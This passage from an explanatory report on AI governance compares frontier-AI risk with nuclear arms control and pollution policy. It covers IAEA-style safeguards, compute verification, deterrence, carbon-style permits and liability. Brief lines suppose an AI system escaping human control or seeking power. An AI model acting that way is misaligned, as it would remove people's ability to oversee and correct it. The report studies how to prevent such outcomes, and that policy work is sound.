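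The history of ozone supports this advice, since the Vienna Convention was only two months old when the ozone hole became public. But governments had decades to repair the damage after that warning, whereas an AI crisis might be too small to change anyone's mind or too large to recover from. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed the public, and the White House Accord followed within three months, but there is still no treaty. A larger incident might produce one, or it might convince each government that it needs to control the technology before its rivals do. Prepared drafts would be most useful in the first weeks after such an incident, before governments settle on a response.

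## Nuclear weapons and reactors as the rival comparison

Writers who doubt that AI risk is like climate change often compare it with nuclear weapons instead. But nuclear weapons have also caused environmental harm, and governments handled that harm very differently from the arms race.

### Fallout, the test ban and nuclear winter

By 1963, the nuclear powers had exploded more than 400 weapons above ground, and winds had carried radioactive fallout around the world. The fallout contained strontium-90, which behaves chemically like calcium, so it passed from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. Researchers in St Louis found about 50 times as much strontium-90 in the baby teeth of children born in 1963 as in those of children born in 1950.

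In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963) gives as one of its aims an end to "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". It allows underground tests only if the debris stays within the testing country's borders. The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to detect underground ones.

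The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign and kept testing in the open air for years. The arms race continued, and the world's stockpile roughly doubled to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. An AI agreement could have the same limited success. If it only required developers to keep their test agents off other people's computers, incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might stop while the systems became more dangerous.

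In the 1980s, scientists warned of another environmental danger, *nuclear winter*. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how a large nuclear war could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and damage ecosystems. Harvests could fail in countries that had no part in the war. An article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, cites recent research suggesting that hundreds of millions or billions of people could die.

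*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes scientists as divided over the climate effects of nuclear war, and the National Academies found major uncertainties at each stage of the causal chain. Like nuclear winter, an AI catastrophe is uncertain because nobody has observed one. But researchers can study parts of nuclear winter separately, for instance by measuring how high smoke from large forest fires rises.

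### Which nuclear problem AI writers have in mind

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups.

| Nuclear subject | Question about AI |
|---|---|
| **The first years of the bomb** | Can anyone control a powerful technology before it spreads? |
| **Cold War rivalry and deterrence** | How can competing states avoid a disaster? |
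| **Treaties and international inspections** | How can states check that others follow the rules? |
| **Nuclear power stations** | How can a regulator make sure that a system is safe? |

Most authors in the four groups treat AI as a security problem, and those who write about power stations treat it as an industrial safety problem. None of the groups is about fallout or nuclear winter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) chooses the security comparison partly because the stakes are similar and partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence.

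Nuclear power stations have some features of both problems. An accident like the one at Chernobyl contaminates other countries, so states have accepted duties to notify each other, but prevention falls mainly to national regulators. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each plant. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that governments could place inspectors with AI developers in the same way.

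Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because people can also learn from it what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China would have the same reason to reject an AI agreement that froze the United States' present advantage.

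### The non-proliferation bargain and how inspectors check it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 treats its members unequally. The five countries that had already tested weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build any. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, provided they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not using it to make bombs.

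The checks, known as *safeguards*, have four steps:

1. **Declaration.** A state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where.
2. **Accounting.** The IAEA compares the records with measurements. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 250 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors measure 541 kg, the missing 9 kg could be a measurement error, but it exceeds the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.
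3. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit the sites, and seals and cameras watch the material between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a total of more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the IAEA may start a special inspection when it considers the information from routine ones insufficient.
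4. **Referral.** The IAEA's Board of Governors can report a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is only one of the reasons there are not more. The inspections have had serious failures. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites, and governments later gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared ones. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and twenty years later sanctions, negotiation and force have not settled the dispute.

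This system would have two problems if applied to AI. The NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the most dangerous AI systems are likely to come from the two leading powers, the United States and China. Both also have a veto in the Security Council, so a referral could not lead to sanctions against either of them. An agreement between them would have to be more like the treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals and inspected each other's.

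### Belfield's International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement

The most detailed adaptation of the nuclear system to AI is Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It compares training a frontier model to enriching uranium, because both use a large, expensive facility to turn a scarce input into something powerful.

| Nuclear system | Belfield's counterpart |
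|---|---|
| **Uranium** | The most advanced AI chips |
| **Enrichment plant** | Data centre that trains frontier models |
| **IAEA** | International AI Agency |
| **NPT** | Secure Chips Agreement |

National regulation would come first. Developers would have to notify their government before any training run above a compute threshold, then around 10²⁶ FLOP, and might later need its approval. The International AI Agency would align these national rules and check that countries applied them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology by helping countries access frontier AI and share its benefits.

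Belfield expects this agency to grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would test models and share their results, and governments would then turn the best practices into common standards. Monitoring would begin with published documents and remote checks, and inspectors would visit data centres last. The IAEA also developed gradually, agreeing on its model for inspections only about thirteen years after its founding in 1957.

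The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join. Members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant, just as the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without safeguards. Chips become obsolete within a few years, so stockpiling them would not let a country escape the restriction for long.

To enforce the agreement, members would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every sale in a register. Reports from six companies would be enough to start it. Members could also check the location of later chips by timing their replies to a coded signal. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light.

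Belfield answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that governments do not agree about the danger, and he replies that testing models will produce the missing evidence. The second is that software is intangible, but he notes that training it takes enormous, visible facilities. The third is that the IAEA itself has failed, which he disputes because it is successful by most assessments.

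The plan's main political weakness is that it may not include China. Belfield thinks an agency limited to the United States and its allies is more likely, and would build the chip agreement on American export controls. Such an arrangement would be like an NPT without the Soviet Union. It might stop smaller countries from starting dangerous projects, but it would leave out the only other country with developers near the frontier, for much the same reason that the Baruch Plan failed.

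### How far chips resemble uranium

Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. Belfield reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a treaty could exempt almost all chips.

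AI chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can find nuclear material with radiation detectors, which would not work for chips. Inspectors also cannot tell what a chip is for by examining it, as they often can with uranium. Reactors usually run on uranium in which 3 to 5% is the fissile isotope, while weapons generally need about 90%, so measuring that percentage can reveal a suspicious purpose.

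A nuclear test also shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, which stations in other countries can detect. A large training run uses so much electricity that satellites and power records can reveal the data centre, but they do not show what the chips inside are computing.

The nuclear comparison becomes much weaker once training ends. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on a pocket-sized drive. Two countries can watch each other dismantle a missile, but neither can reliably confirm that the other has deleted every copy of a model, and ordinary training creates many copies. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement has to prevent dangerous models from being trained at all.

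Better algorithms weaken a limit on chips, just as they weaken a cap on energy use. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training it in the same time three years from now would take about 3,700 chips at the slowest rate and a single chip at the fastest. Limits on uranium don't weaken in this way, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material however good its design.

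*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that without an equivalent of nuclear material, an AI agency would copy the IAEA's structure but lack the knowledge its judgements rest on. Belfield's answer, that training is physical even if models are not, works as long as training needs huge data centres. He accepts that his plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many small sites. At Barnett's slower rate, chip controls could still provide several years, which might be enough to negotiate something better.

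### Checking a limit on compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how inspectors might check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have two tasks, much as the IAEA did after its failure in Iraq: checking that developers have described their declared projects truthfully, and checking that there are no undeclared projects in known or hidden data centres.

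They propose six largely independent ways of checking:

- security features inside the chips that record what they have done
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The sensors would let inspectors compare a data centre's computing with what the developer has declared. If the data centre's power use implies 100 units of computing in a month, and the developer's declared projects add up to 70, the developer would have to explain the other 30. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results.

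Several unreliable checks can be useful together. In the earlier example of a race that might end in any round, an agreement held only if the players would detect at least 43% of cheating. Two independent checks that each caught 30% would together catch 51%. But a state that can silence its whistleblowers may also be able to coach the staff inspectors interview, so the checks may not be fully independent.

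The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon. The technical ones need much more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until that research is done. If inspectors could not trust the equipment, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require the owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off. Compliance would be simple to check, but the shutdown would be very expensive because the same chips provide AI services that people already use.

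Inspections might also expose a company's models to theft or give whoever controls the monitoring too much power. Baker and colleagues suggest technology that checks a claim without revealing the underlying data, and a requirement that several parties approve any enforcement action.

### Deterrence and the missing second strike

The threat of retaliation, as well as inspections, restrained the nuclear powers. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither could gain by attacking first. They had this ability mainly because neither could find all of the other's submarines. Strategists call the ability *second-strike capability* and the resulting standoff *mutual assured destruction*.

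*Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that AI has no equivalent, because a country would have no comparable way to strike back if its rival built a controllable superintelligence first. Tan reaches a similar conclusion from the race model described earlier. A leader who decides against a nuclear attack avoids the retaliation, so the size of the disaster is a reason for restraint. But a leader who decides against deploying AGI still faces the disaster if the rival deploys it.

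One reply is that the loser of an AI race would still have its nuclear weapons. To remove that threat, the winner's AI would have to find submarines, disable the systems that command them or stop nearly every missile. Nobody knows whether it could, or how soon. *Why AGI is not like climate change* also mentions that rivals might steal the winning model or build their own, and then the lead would not last.

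*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a different form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence, for example with cyberattacks or, in the worst case, strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to start such a project. Because the threat is to stop the project before it succeeds, it does not depend on a second strike.

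But a project close to a dangerous breakthrough, unlike a missile launch, may not be visible. A government could act too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war if it acted on suspicion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that sabotage could escalate to nuclear conflict. They also expect the standoff to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would eventually make projects harder to stop. The delay might leave more time for safety research, but states might use it to build AI systems that strongly favour their own side, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. MAIM therefore seems more useful for gaining time to reach an agreement than for replacing one.

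Some analysts think that equality between the rivals would help. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* notes that nuclear weapons have been used only when a single state had them, and estimates that China is seven months behind the United States in AI. The history is suggestive, but parity calmed the nuclear rivalry because both sides could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Without that ability, a close race may be the most dangerous kind. A model by Stafford and colleagues, included in Hatz's review, has that result. Seven months is also a long time in AI. At the recent rate on METR's measure, the length of the software tasks that models can complete nearly triples in that time.

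### If AI is a security problem

A security agreement could begin with only two members, because the United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers. Barnett imagines the two countries reaching a deal and then bringing in their allies, and points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

Nuclear diplomacy is a less encouraging model than it was. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The NPT's review conference that year also ended without consensus. Perry World House doubts that the old approach, designed for two superpowers, can work now that China is becoming a third. It sees more room for agreement on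 the use of AI in nuclear systems.

Some talks on AI have started with nuclear risks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese specialists warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that month that fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the two presidents' agenda. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists the specialists' proposals: nuclear systems would be off limits, humans would have to control any consequential cyberattack, and a hotline would connect the two governments after an incident. These measures would make an accidental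 war less likely, but they would not limit how powerful AI systems become.

Treating AI as a security problem also encourages secrecy. Under the "born secret" doctrine in American law, information about designing nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the doctrine as a precedent for restricting research ideas. The case for such restrictions is serious, because a published algorithm could make a limit on chips ineffective. But secrecy would also keep safety research from people who need it and leave scientific panels with even less evidence than they have now. Secrecy may not last long either. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got through the security around the first atomic bomb.

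Secrecy can also make inspections harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because governments will be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to those sites. A government that takes the security view seriously may do the opposite and move its best models onto a military base. If it wants an agreement later, it should keep those models where inspectors can visit.

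Countries with no frontier developers have the most to lose from the nuclear approach. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the nuclear system as a form of domination, because countries without weapons have little control over how nuclear powers enforce the rules. Belfield concedes that an agreement on chips could draw the same complaint. If AI is a kind of pollution, by contrast, a country has a claim to be heard because the harm could reach it.

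Countries without nuclear weapons have used that argument. They held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, which presented research on fallout and helped produce the 2017 treaty banning the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The campaign against fallout achieved more, since the evidence from children's teeth helped persuade Kennedy to sign the test ban. But Kennedy could stop the fallout without giving up the weapons, whereas the countries at risk from frontier AI would be asking the United States and China to limit the technology itself.

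The two approaches can be combined. In July 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and other leaders signed the Rome Declaration, which Common Dreams describes as calling for both a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI and the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons. The United States and China could negotiate limits and inspect each other, as nuclear rivals have done. An international body that included the other countries could receive the inspectors' main findings and question both governments about them. The two powers would have to reveal somewhat more than they would like, but other countries would have more reason to trust the agreement and help enforce it.

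## Taxes, tradable permits and liability

A treaty binds governments, which then have to change what their own companies do. Environmental economists usually want polluters to pay for the damage they cause, so that each company looks for the cheapest way to reduce it. Governments can do this with a tax, a market in permits or the threat of lawsuits, and writers on AI have proposed all three.

### How polluters come to pay

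The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax equal to the damage could correct an externality. Suppose each tonne of soot from a factory does $55 of damage to the neighbours. The factory can cut its first tonne for $10, and each further tonne costs $10 more than the one before. It cuts nothing without a tax, but with a tax of $55 a tonne it cuts five tonnes and pays the tax on the rest, because cutting a sixth would cost $60. This is also the best result for society, because cutting the sixth tonne would cost $5 more than the damage it prevented.

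Under *cap-and-trade*, the government sets a limit on total pollution, divides it into permits and lets companies buy and sell them. Suppose two factories must each cut one tonne of pollution, and cutting a tonne costs factory A $20 and factory B $80. If B pays A $50 to make both cuts, each saves $30 and pollution still falls by two tonnes.

Liability makes polluters pay after the harm occurs, when the victims sue. A factory with a 1% chance each year of a leak that would do $10 million of damage can expect to pay an average of $100,000 a year, so it has reason to install any valve that prevents the leak and costs less than that per year. The government does not need to know the risk in advance, because the factory, which knows its own equipment best, has to estimate it.

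### Weitzman's rule for choosing between a tax and a cap

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gave the standard analysis of whether to use a tax or a cap. A regulator who knew all the costs and all the damage could get the same result with either. The choice matters because regulators misjudge how much it costs companies to cut pollution. If cutting costs more than expected, a tax leads companies to cut less than planned, while a cap makes them carry out the planned cuts at the higher cost. The regulator is therefore choosing whether to leave the amount of pollution uncertain, with a tax, or the cost of reducing it, with a cap.

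Weitzman's rule compares two slopes. Let *b* be how quickly the damage from one more tonne rises as pollution grows, and *c* how quickly the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as the cuts get deeper. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*²

A tax is better when *b* is smaller than *c*, and a cap is better when *b* is larger. Suppose *c* is 1 and the regulator's estimate is typically off by 10, so σ² is 100. If the damage curve is nearly flat, with *b* at 0.25, a tax is better by 37.5. If the curve is steep, with *b* at 4, a cap is better by 150.

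If the curve is flat, the tonnes that exceed the plan do about as much harm as any others, so preventing them whatever the cost would be wasteful. A small excess can be ruinous when the curve is steep. Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so the government does better to order the number it needs than to offer a price per flight and see how many airlines respond.

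One year's carbon dioxide adds little to what is already in the air, so each extra tonne emitted that year does about the same damage, which is why many economists have preferred a carbon tax. With AI, more computing power might add little danger up to some level of capability, after which the next system could escape human control. Such a steep rise in danger would favour a cap, provided the cap is below the dangerous level. Nobody knows where that level is, so a cap could be set too high to prevent the loss of control.

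*Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023) points out that uncertainty about the benefits of control does not appear in Weitzman's formula for choosing between a tax and a cap. Under that formula, even deep uncertainty about the danger does not by itself favour either policy. Companies respond to their own costs, so news about the damage does not change their behaviour under a tax or a cap.

This holds only if errors in estimating cost and damage are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI. If a new training method proves more powerful than expected, developers give up more profit by holding back, and the danger is probably greater too. Under a fixed tax, they would build more when they should build less. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that a cap gains an advantage over a tax when costs and damage tend to be high together.

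National governments may still choose the wrong tool. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended the rule to pollution that crosses borders and found that each government does best for itself by comparing its own two slopes. In the steep case above, *b* is 4 for the whole world. A country that bears 5% of the damage has a *b* of only 0.2, which is less than a *c* of 1, so it prefers a tax although the world needs a cap.

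### The price of a catastrophe

Pigou's tax is hard to apply to catastrophic risk because the correct rate depends on a probability that nobody knows. By the valuation used earlier, the lives of all Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion, so a training run with a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction should carry a tax of $4.4 billion for the American deaths alone. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the tax should be $4.4 million. The larger tax would stop many projects, and a leading developer would hardly notice the smaller one.

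*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of possible AI taxes by Faivre and Cen, reaches a similar conclusion. They count catastrophic risk as a potential externality but describe the capability, probability and expected harm involved as "inherently speculative". They add that fear of a catastrophe, and society's response to that fear, impose costs even if the catastrophe never happens.

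Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on unusually high profits may be suitable for the risks of large models. It would reach the companies that gain most, without anyone having to trace a particular harm to a particular model. But they acknowledge that it would not put a price on dangerous choices. If racing earns a developer 100 and caution earns it 60, a 20% tax on profits leaves 80 and 48, so racing is still more profitable.

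The revenue from a tax on AI companies could matter more than the incentive it creates. In 2026 the US government provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. A tax on the industry could pay for much more testing. Congress can also pass tax laws with a simple majority, whereas most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. But the revenue would help only if the law reserved it for oversight.

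Lower tax rates for developers whose systems do well on safety benchmarks would restore some of the incentive to reduce risk. Faivre and Cen warn that a company might then pass the benchmarks without reducing the underlying risk. They also worry that companies treat a tax as paying for permission to cause harm. That is tolerable for factory smoke, which disperses, but not for irreversible harm.

### What Europe learned from capping carbon

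Setting a cap does not require putting a price on the damage, but someone still has to choose the limit and measure what counts towards it. The European Union (EU) has done this for carbon dioxide the longest. Its permit market began in 2005 and covers more than 10,000 power stations, factories and other sites, along with aviation since 2012. Companies must surrender one permit for each tonne they emit.

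*The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) estimates how much the scheme reduced industrial emissions in each period.

| Period | How the market worked | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **2005–2007** | A trial, with too many permits | Modest |
| **2008–2012** | A tighter cap, but a recession left companies with spare permits | 12% |
| **2013–2020** | A cap that fell every year, more auctions and a reserve to absorb spare permits | 18% |
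| **2021–2023** | A cap that fell faster | 41% |

The trial failed because governments set the first caps without verified data on emissions. When the 2005 figures came out, companies discovered they had more permits than they needed. They could not save the extra ones for the next period, so the price collapsed. According to Löfgren, Burtraw and colleagues, existing firms also got about 97% of the permits free in the first two periods.

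Emissions from sites in the EU's carbon market fell by half between 2005 and 2024, while the EU's other emissions fell by only 17%. That comparison overstates the market's effect, because industry also faced the financial crisis and Chinese competition. Bogachev and Venmans therefore compared sites inside the market with similar ones outside it in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Combustion plants, for example, have to take part only if their capacity exceeds 20 megawatts, and a plant just above that threshold is otherwise much like one just below it.

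This evidence is fairly strong but has some limits. The sample consists mainly of smaller sites, although the larger ones cut emissions slightly more. After 2015, governments also introduced policies for sites outside the market, so the later estimates compare the market with those policies rather than with no policy. Earlier studies that Bogachev and Venmans review found no effect in Britain up to 2012 but a 20% reduction in Germany between 2007 and 2010. Year-to-year figures need particular care. For example, Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, attributes most of a 5.5% fall in German industrial emissions in 2025 to a weak economy.

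The EU's carbon market has been better at spreading technology than at creating it. Delbeke (2025), who once ran the European Commission's climate department, finds in *EU ETS at 20!* that the market helped companies adopt low-carbon technology once it was cheap, but had limited success with unproven technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* makes the same point about an American market in the pollution that causes acid rain. That market worked well in the 1990s partly because power stations could install scrubbers, an existing technology that removes sulphur from smoke. A market for AI might likewise spread known security measures and tests without producing the missing method for controlling very capable systems.

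Even a successful cap needs political support for decades. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in July to let companies keep free permits for longer and use international carbon credits from 2036. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) describes a leaked compromise in November that would protect industry from rising carbon costs. AI developers would have the same reasons to lobby, and could also argue that a tighter cap would help China.

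### Christoph's permits for compute

In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which proposes a similar market for computing power. Christoph chose compute because cloud companies already meter and bill it, whereas judging what a model can do is partly subjective. The scheme has five steps:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using the amount of compute and other signs of capability.
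2. It caps the total compute available for those runs in a given period.
3. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards and the danger of misuse, and their findings set a *risk multiplier*.
4. The developer obtains permits for its compute times the multiplier, and can trade them.
5. Random audits and rising penalties make cheating more expensive than complying.

Christoph gives no multipliers or prices, so suppose, for illustration, that a developer plans a run of 3×10²⁶ FLOP and permits cost $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP.

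| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk multiplier** | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| **Permits needed** | 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP | 4.5×10²⁶ FLOP |
| **Cost of permits** | $24 million | $45 million |

The developer earns $21 million from the better rating, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on improving its safeguards. An ordinary limit on compute would not reward the improvement.

A developer whose model would bring in $1 billion a year would earn $21 million in about eight days, so it would not delay release by a month for extra testing to save that amount. But the value of a better rating depends on the permit price, which rises when permits are scarce. If a tight cap pushed the price up to $10 million for each 10²⁴ FLOP, the better rating would be worth $2.1 billion. If the regulator issued too many permits, as European governments did in 2005, it would be worth almost nothing.

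The multiplier also changes how many runs the cap allows. Permits totalling 9×10²⁷ FLOP would allow 20 runs of this size at a multiplier of 1.5, or 37 at 0.8. Allowing more runs makes sense if they really are safer. But if developers learn to get good ratings without becoming safer, the scheme would permit nearly twice as many dangerous runs.

Christoph compares the multipliers to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required little capital for mortgage securities with top credit ratings, and many of those securities then lost much of their value. The sellers had paid the agencies for the ratings. An AI regulator could reduce the risk of a similar failure by choosing the evaluators itself and charging developers a fee.

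A month earlier, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) published a different proposal with a similar name, *AI Cap-and-Trade*. They want to limit the compute that companies use to run their models, both to cut emissions and to help universities and smaller companies compete. They estimate that an average query takes about 8×10¹⁴ FLOP. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, OpenAI would need around 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer its users, about as much as it takes to train one of the largest models.

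Under Bornstein and Bedi's system, a company could profit from running its models more efficiently. That suits their aims, because an answer that takes less electricity causes less pollution. Efficiency does little for safety, since a system that can plan a cyberattack is no less dangerous if it runs on fewer chips. They expect that having more companies in the market would improve safety somewhat by reducing the unchecked power of a handful of companies. But the race models described earlier suggest that more competitors could also increase the danger.

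### How well compute measures danger

Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". Those who defend compute as a proxy usually argue that nothing else is as practical to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is easy to count before a model exists and hard to get around, and that outsiders can check it. Compute also tends to rise with capability because of *scaling laws*, the regular improvement in models' predictions as developers train them with more compute. The paper acknowledges that the link between compute and risk is disputed and could weaken if training methods changed.

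A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, but the danger from a given amount of compute depends on what people use it for. Carbon markets have a milder form of this problem. The Federation of American Scientists notes that credits for a tonne of carbon stored in a forest and a tonne removed by a machine can trade as equals, although the forest may burn down. For AI, the risk multiplier has to account for most of the difference between a harmless run and a dangerous one, and estimating it requires the same judgements about capability that counting compute was supposed to avoid.

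Progress in algorithms would weaken this cap, as it does limits on chips and energy use. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years, and a fixed cap then allows eight times as much effective compute. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to lower the cap by about 65% a year, whereas Europe's carbon cap is falling by 2.2 to 4.4% a year. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) said regulators might have to keep lowering the thresholds in their rules. If they did so for long enough, rules written for a few giant developers would apply to universities and small companies.

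The cap could speed up progress in training efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the cost as a result. Carbon markets are supposed to encourage efficiency, since a factory that burns less coal to make the same steel does less damage. But in AI, a more efficient training method lets people build the same dangerous model with fewer permits.

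Developers could also avoid the rules by splitting a training run into stages. If the rules apply above 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could divide a run of 3×10²⁶ into four stages of 0.75×10²⁶, each building on the last. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* proposes closing this gap with an accounting method that traces all the computations that contributed to a model's output. Regulators would need very detailed records to apply it. A training permit also doesn't cover the software around the model or the compute used to run it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's capabilities increasingly depend on both.

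Developers could also move abroad. Sterner, Burtraw and colleagues (2026) review the European carbon market's first twenty years in *Happy Birthday* and find that the market limited leakage. But Europe gave free permits to the industries most likely to leave, and a steelworks is expensive to move. An AI developer can rent a data centre in another country and send the finished model home over the internet. Controls on the supply of chips would slow such a move.

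For these reasons, compute seems more useful for deciding which models to examine than for setting a price. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute as one of the best available ways to identify models that need further scrutiny. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time on an unnecessary test. A price per FLOP, by contrast, gives every developer a slightly wrong incentive, and the error grows as the technology changes.

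### Liability when nobody can pay

Liability avoids the problem of measuring danger in advance, because a court can look at what happened. It also uses what developers know about their own systems. But it deters developers only from harm they could afford to pay for.

Suppose a company with assets of $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. Society's expected loss is $50 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $5 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying out $500 billion. A $10 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade the company to buy it. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The owners would have a reason to be careful because they would die too, but a developer in a race may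 go ahead anyway.

Keep the Future Human's appendices set out a *strict liability* regime for AGI. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that the company was careless, which would help them greatly with systems that even their developers do not fully understand. But strict liability would not increase the amount the company could pay.

A common remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a developer's mistakes has reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they are poor, so the developer faces part of the cost before anything goes wrong. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957. Each site now has $500 million of private cover, and after a serious accident all the operators would contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima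 accident has cost roughly ten times as much.

Insurance for AI would reach the same limit sooner. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $700 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, far less than the $5 trillion in the example. Insurers also set prices using records of past losses, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. Compulsory insurance could still work well for large but survivable harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, and the precautions that prevent those harms might prevent some worse ones.

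Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should deal with uninsurable disasters by charging developers for near misses. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for the harm plus *punitive damages* that reflected the larger risk. In the example above, suppose that 100 near misses occur for every disaster. Damages of $50 billion per near miss would add up to the full $5 trillion. With a 1% chance of disaster, the company could expect one near miss and $50 billion in damages, the same as society's expected loss. It would then buy the $10 billion precaution.

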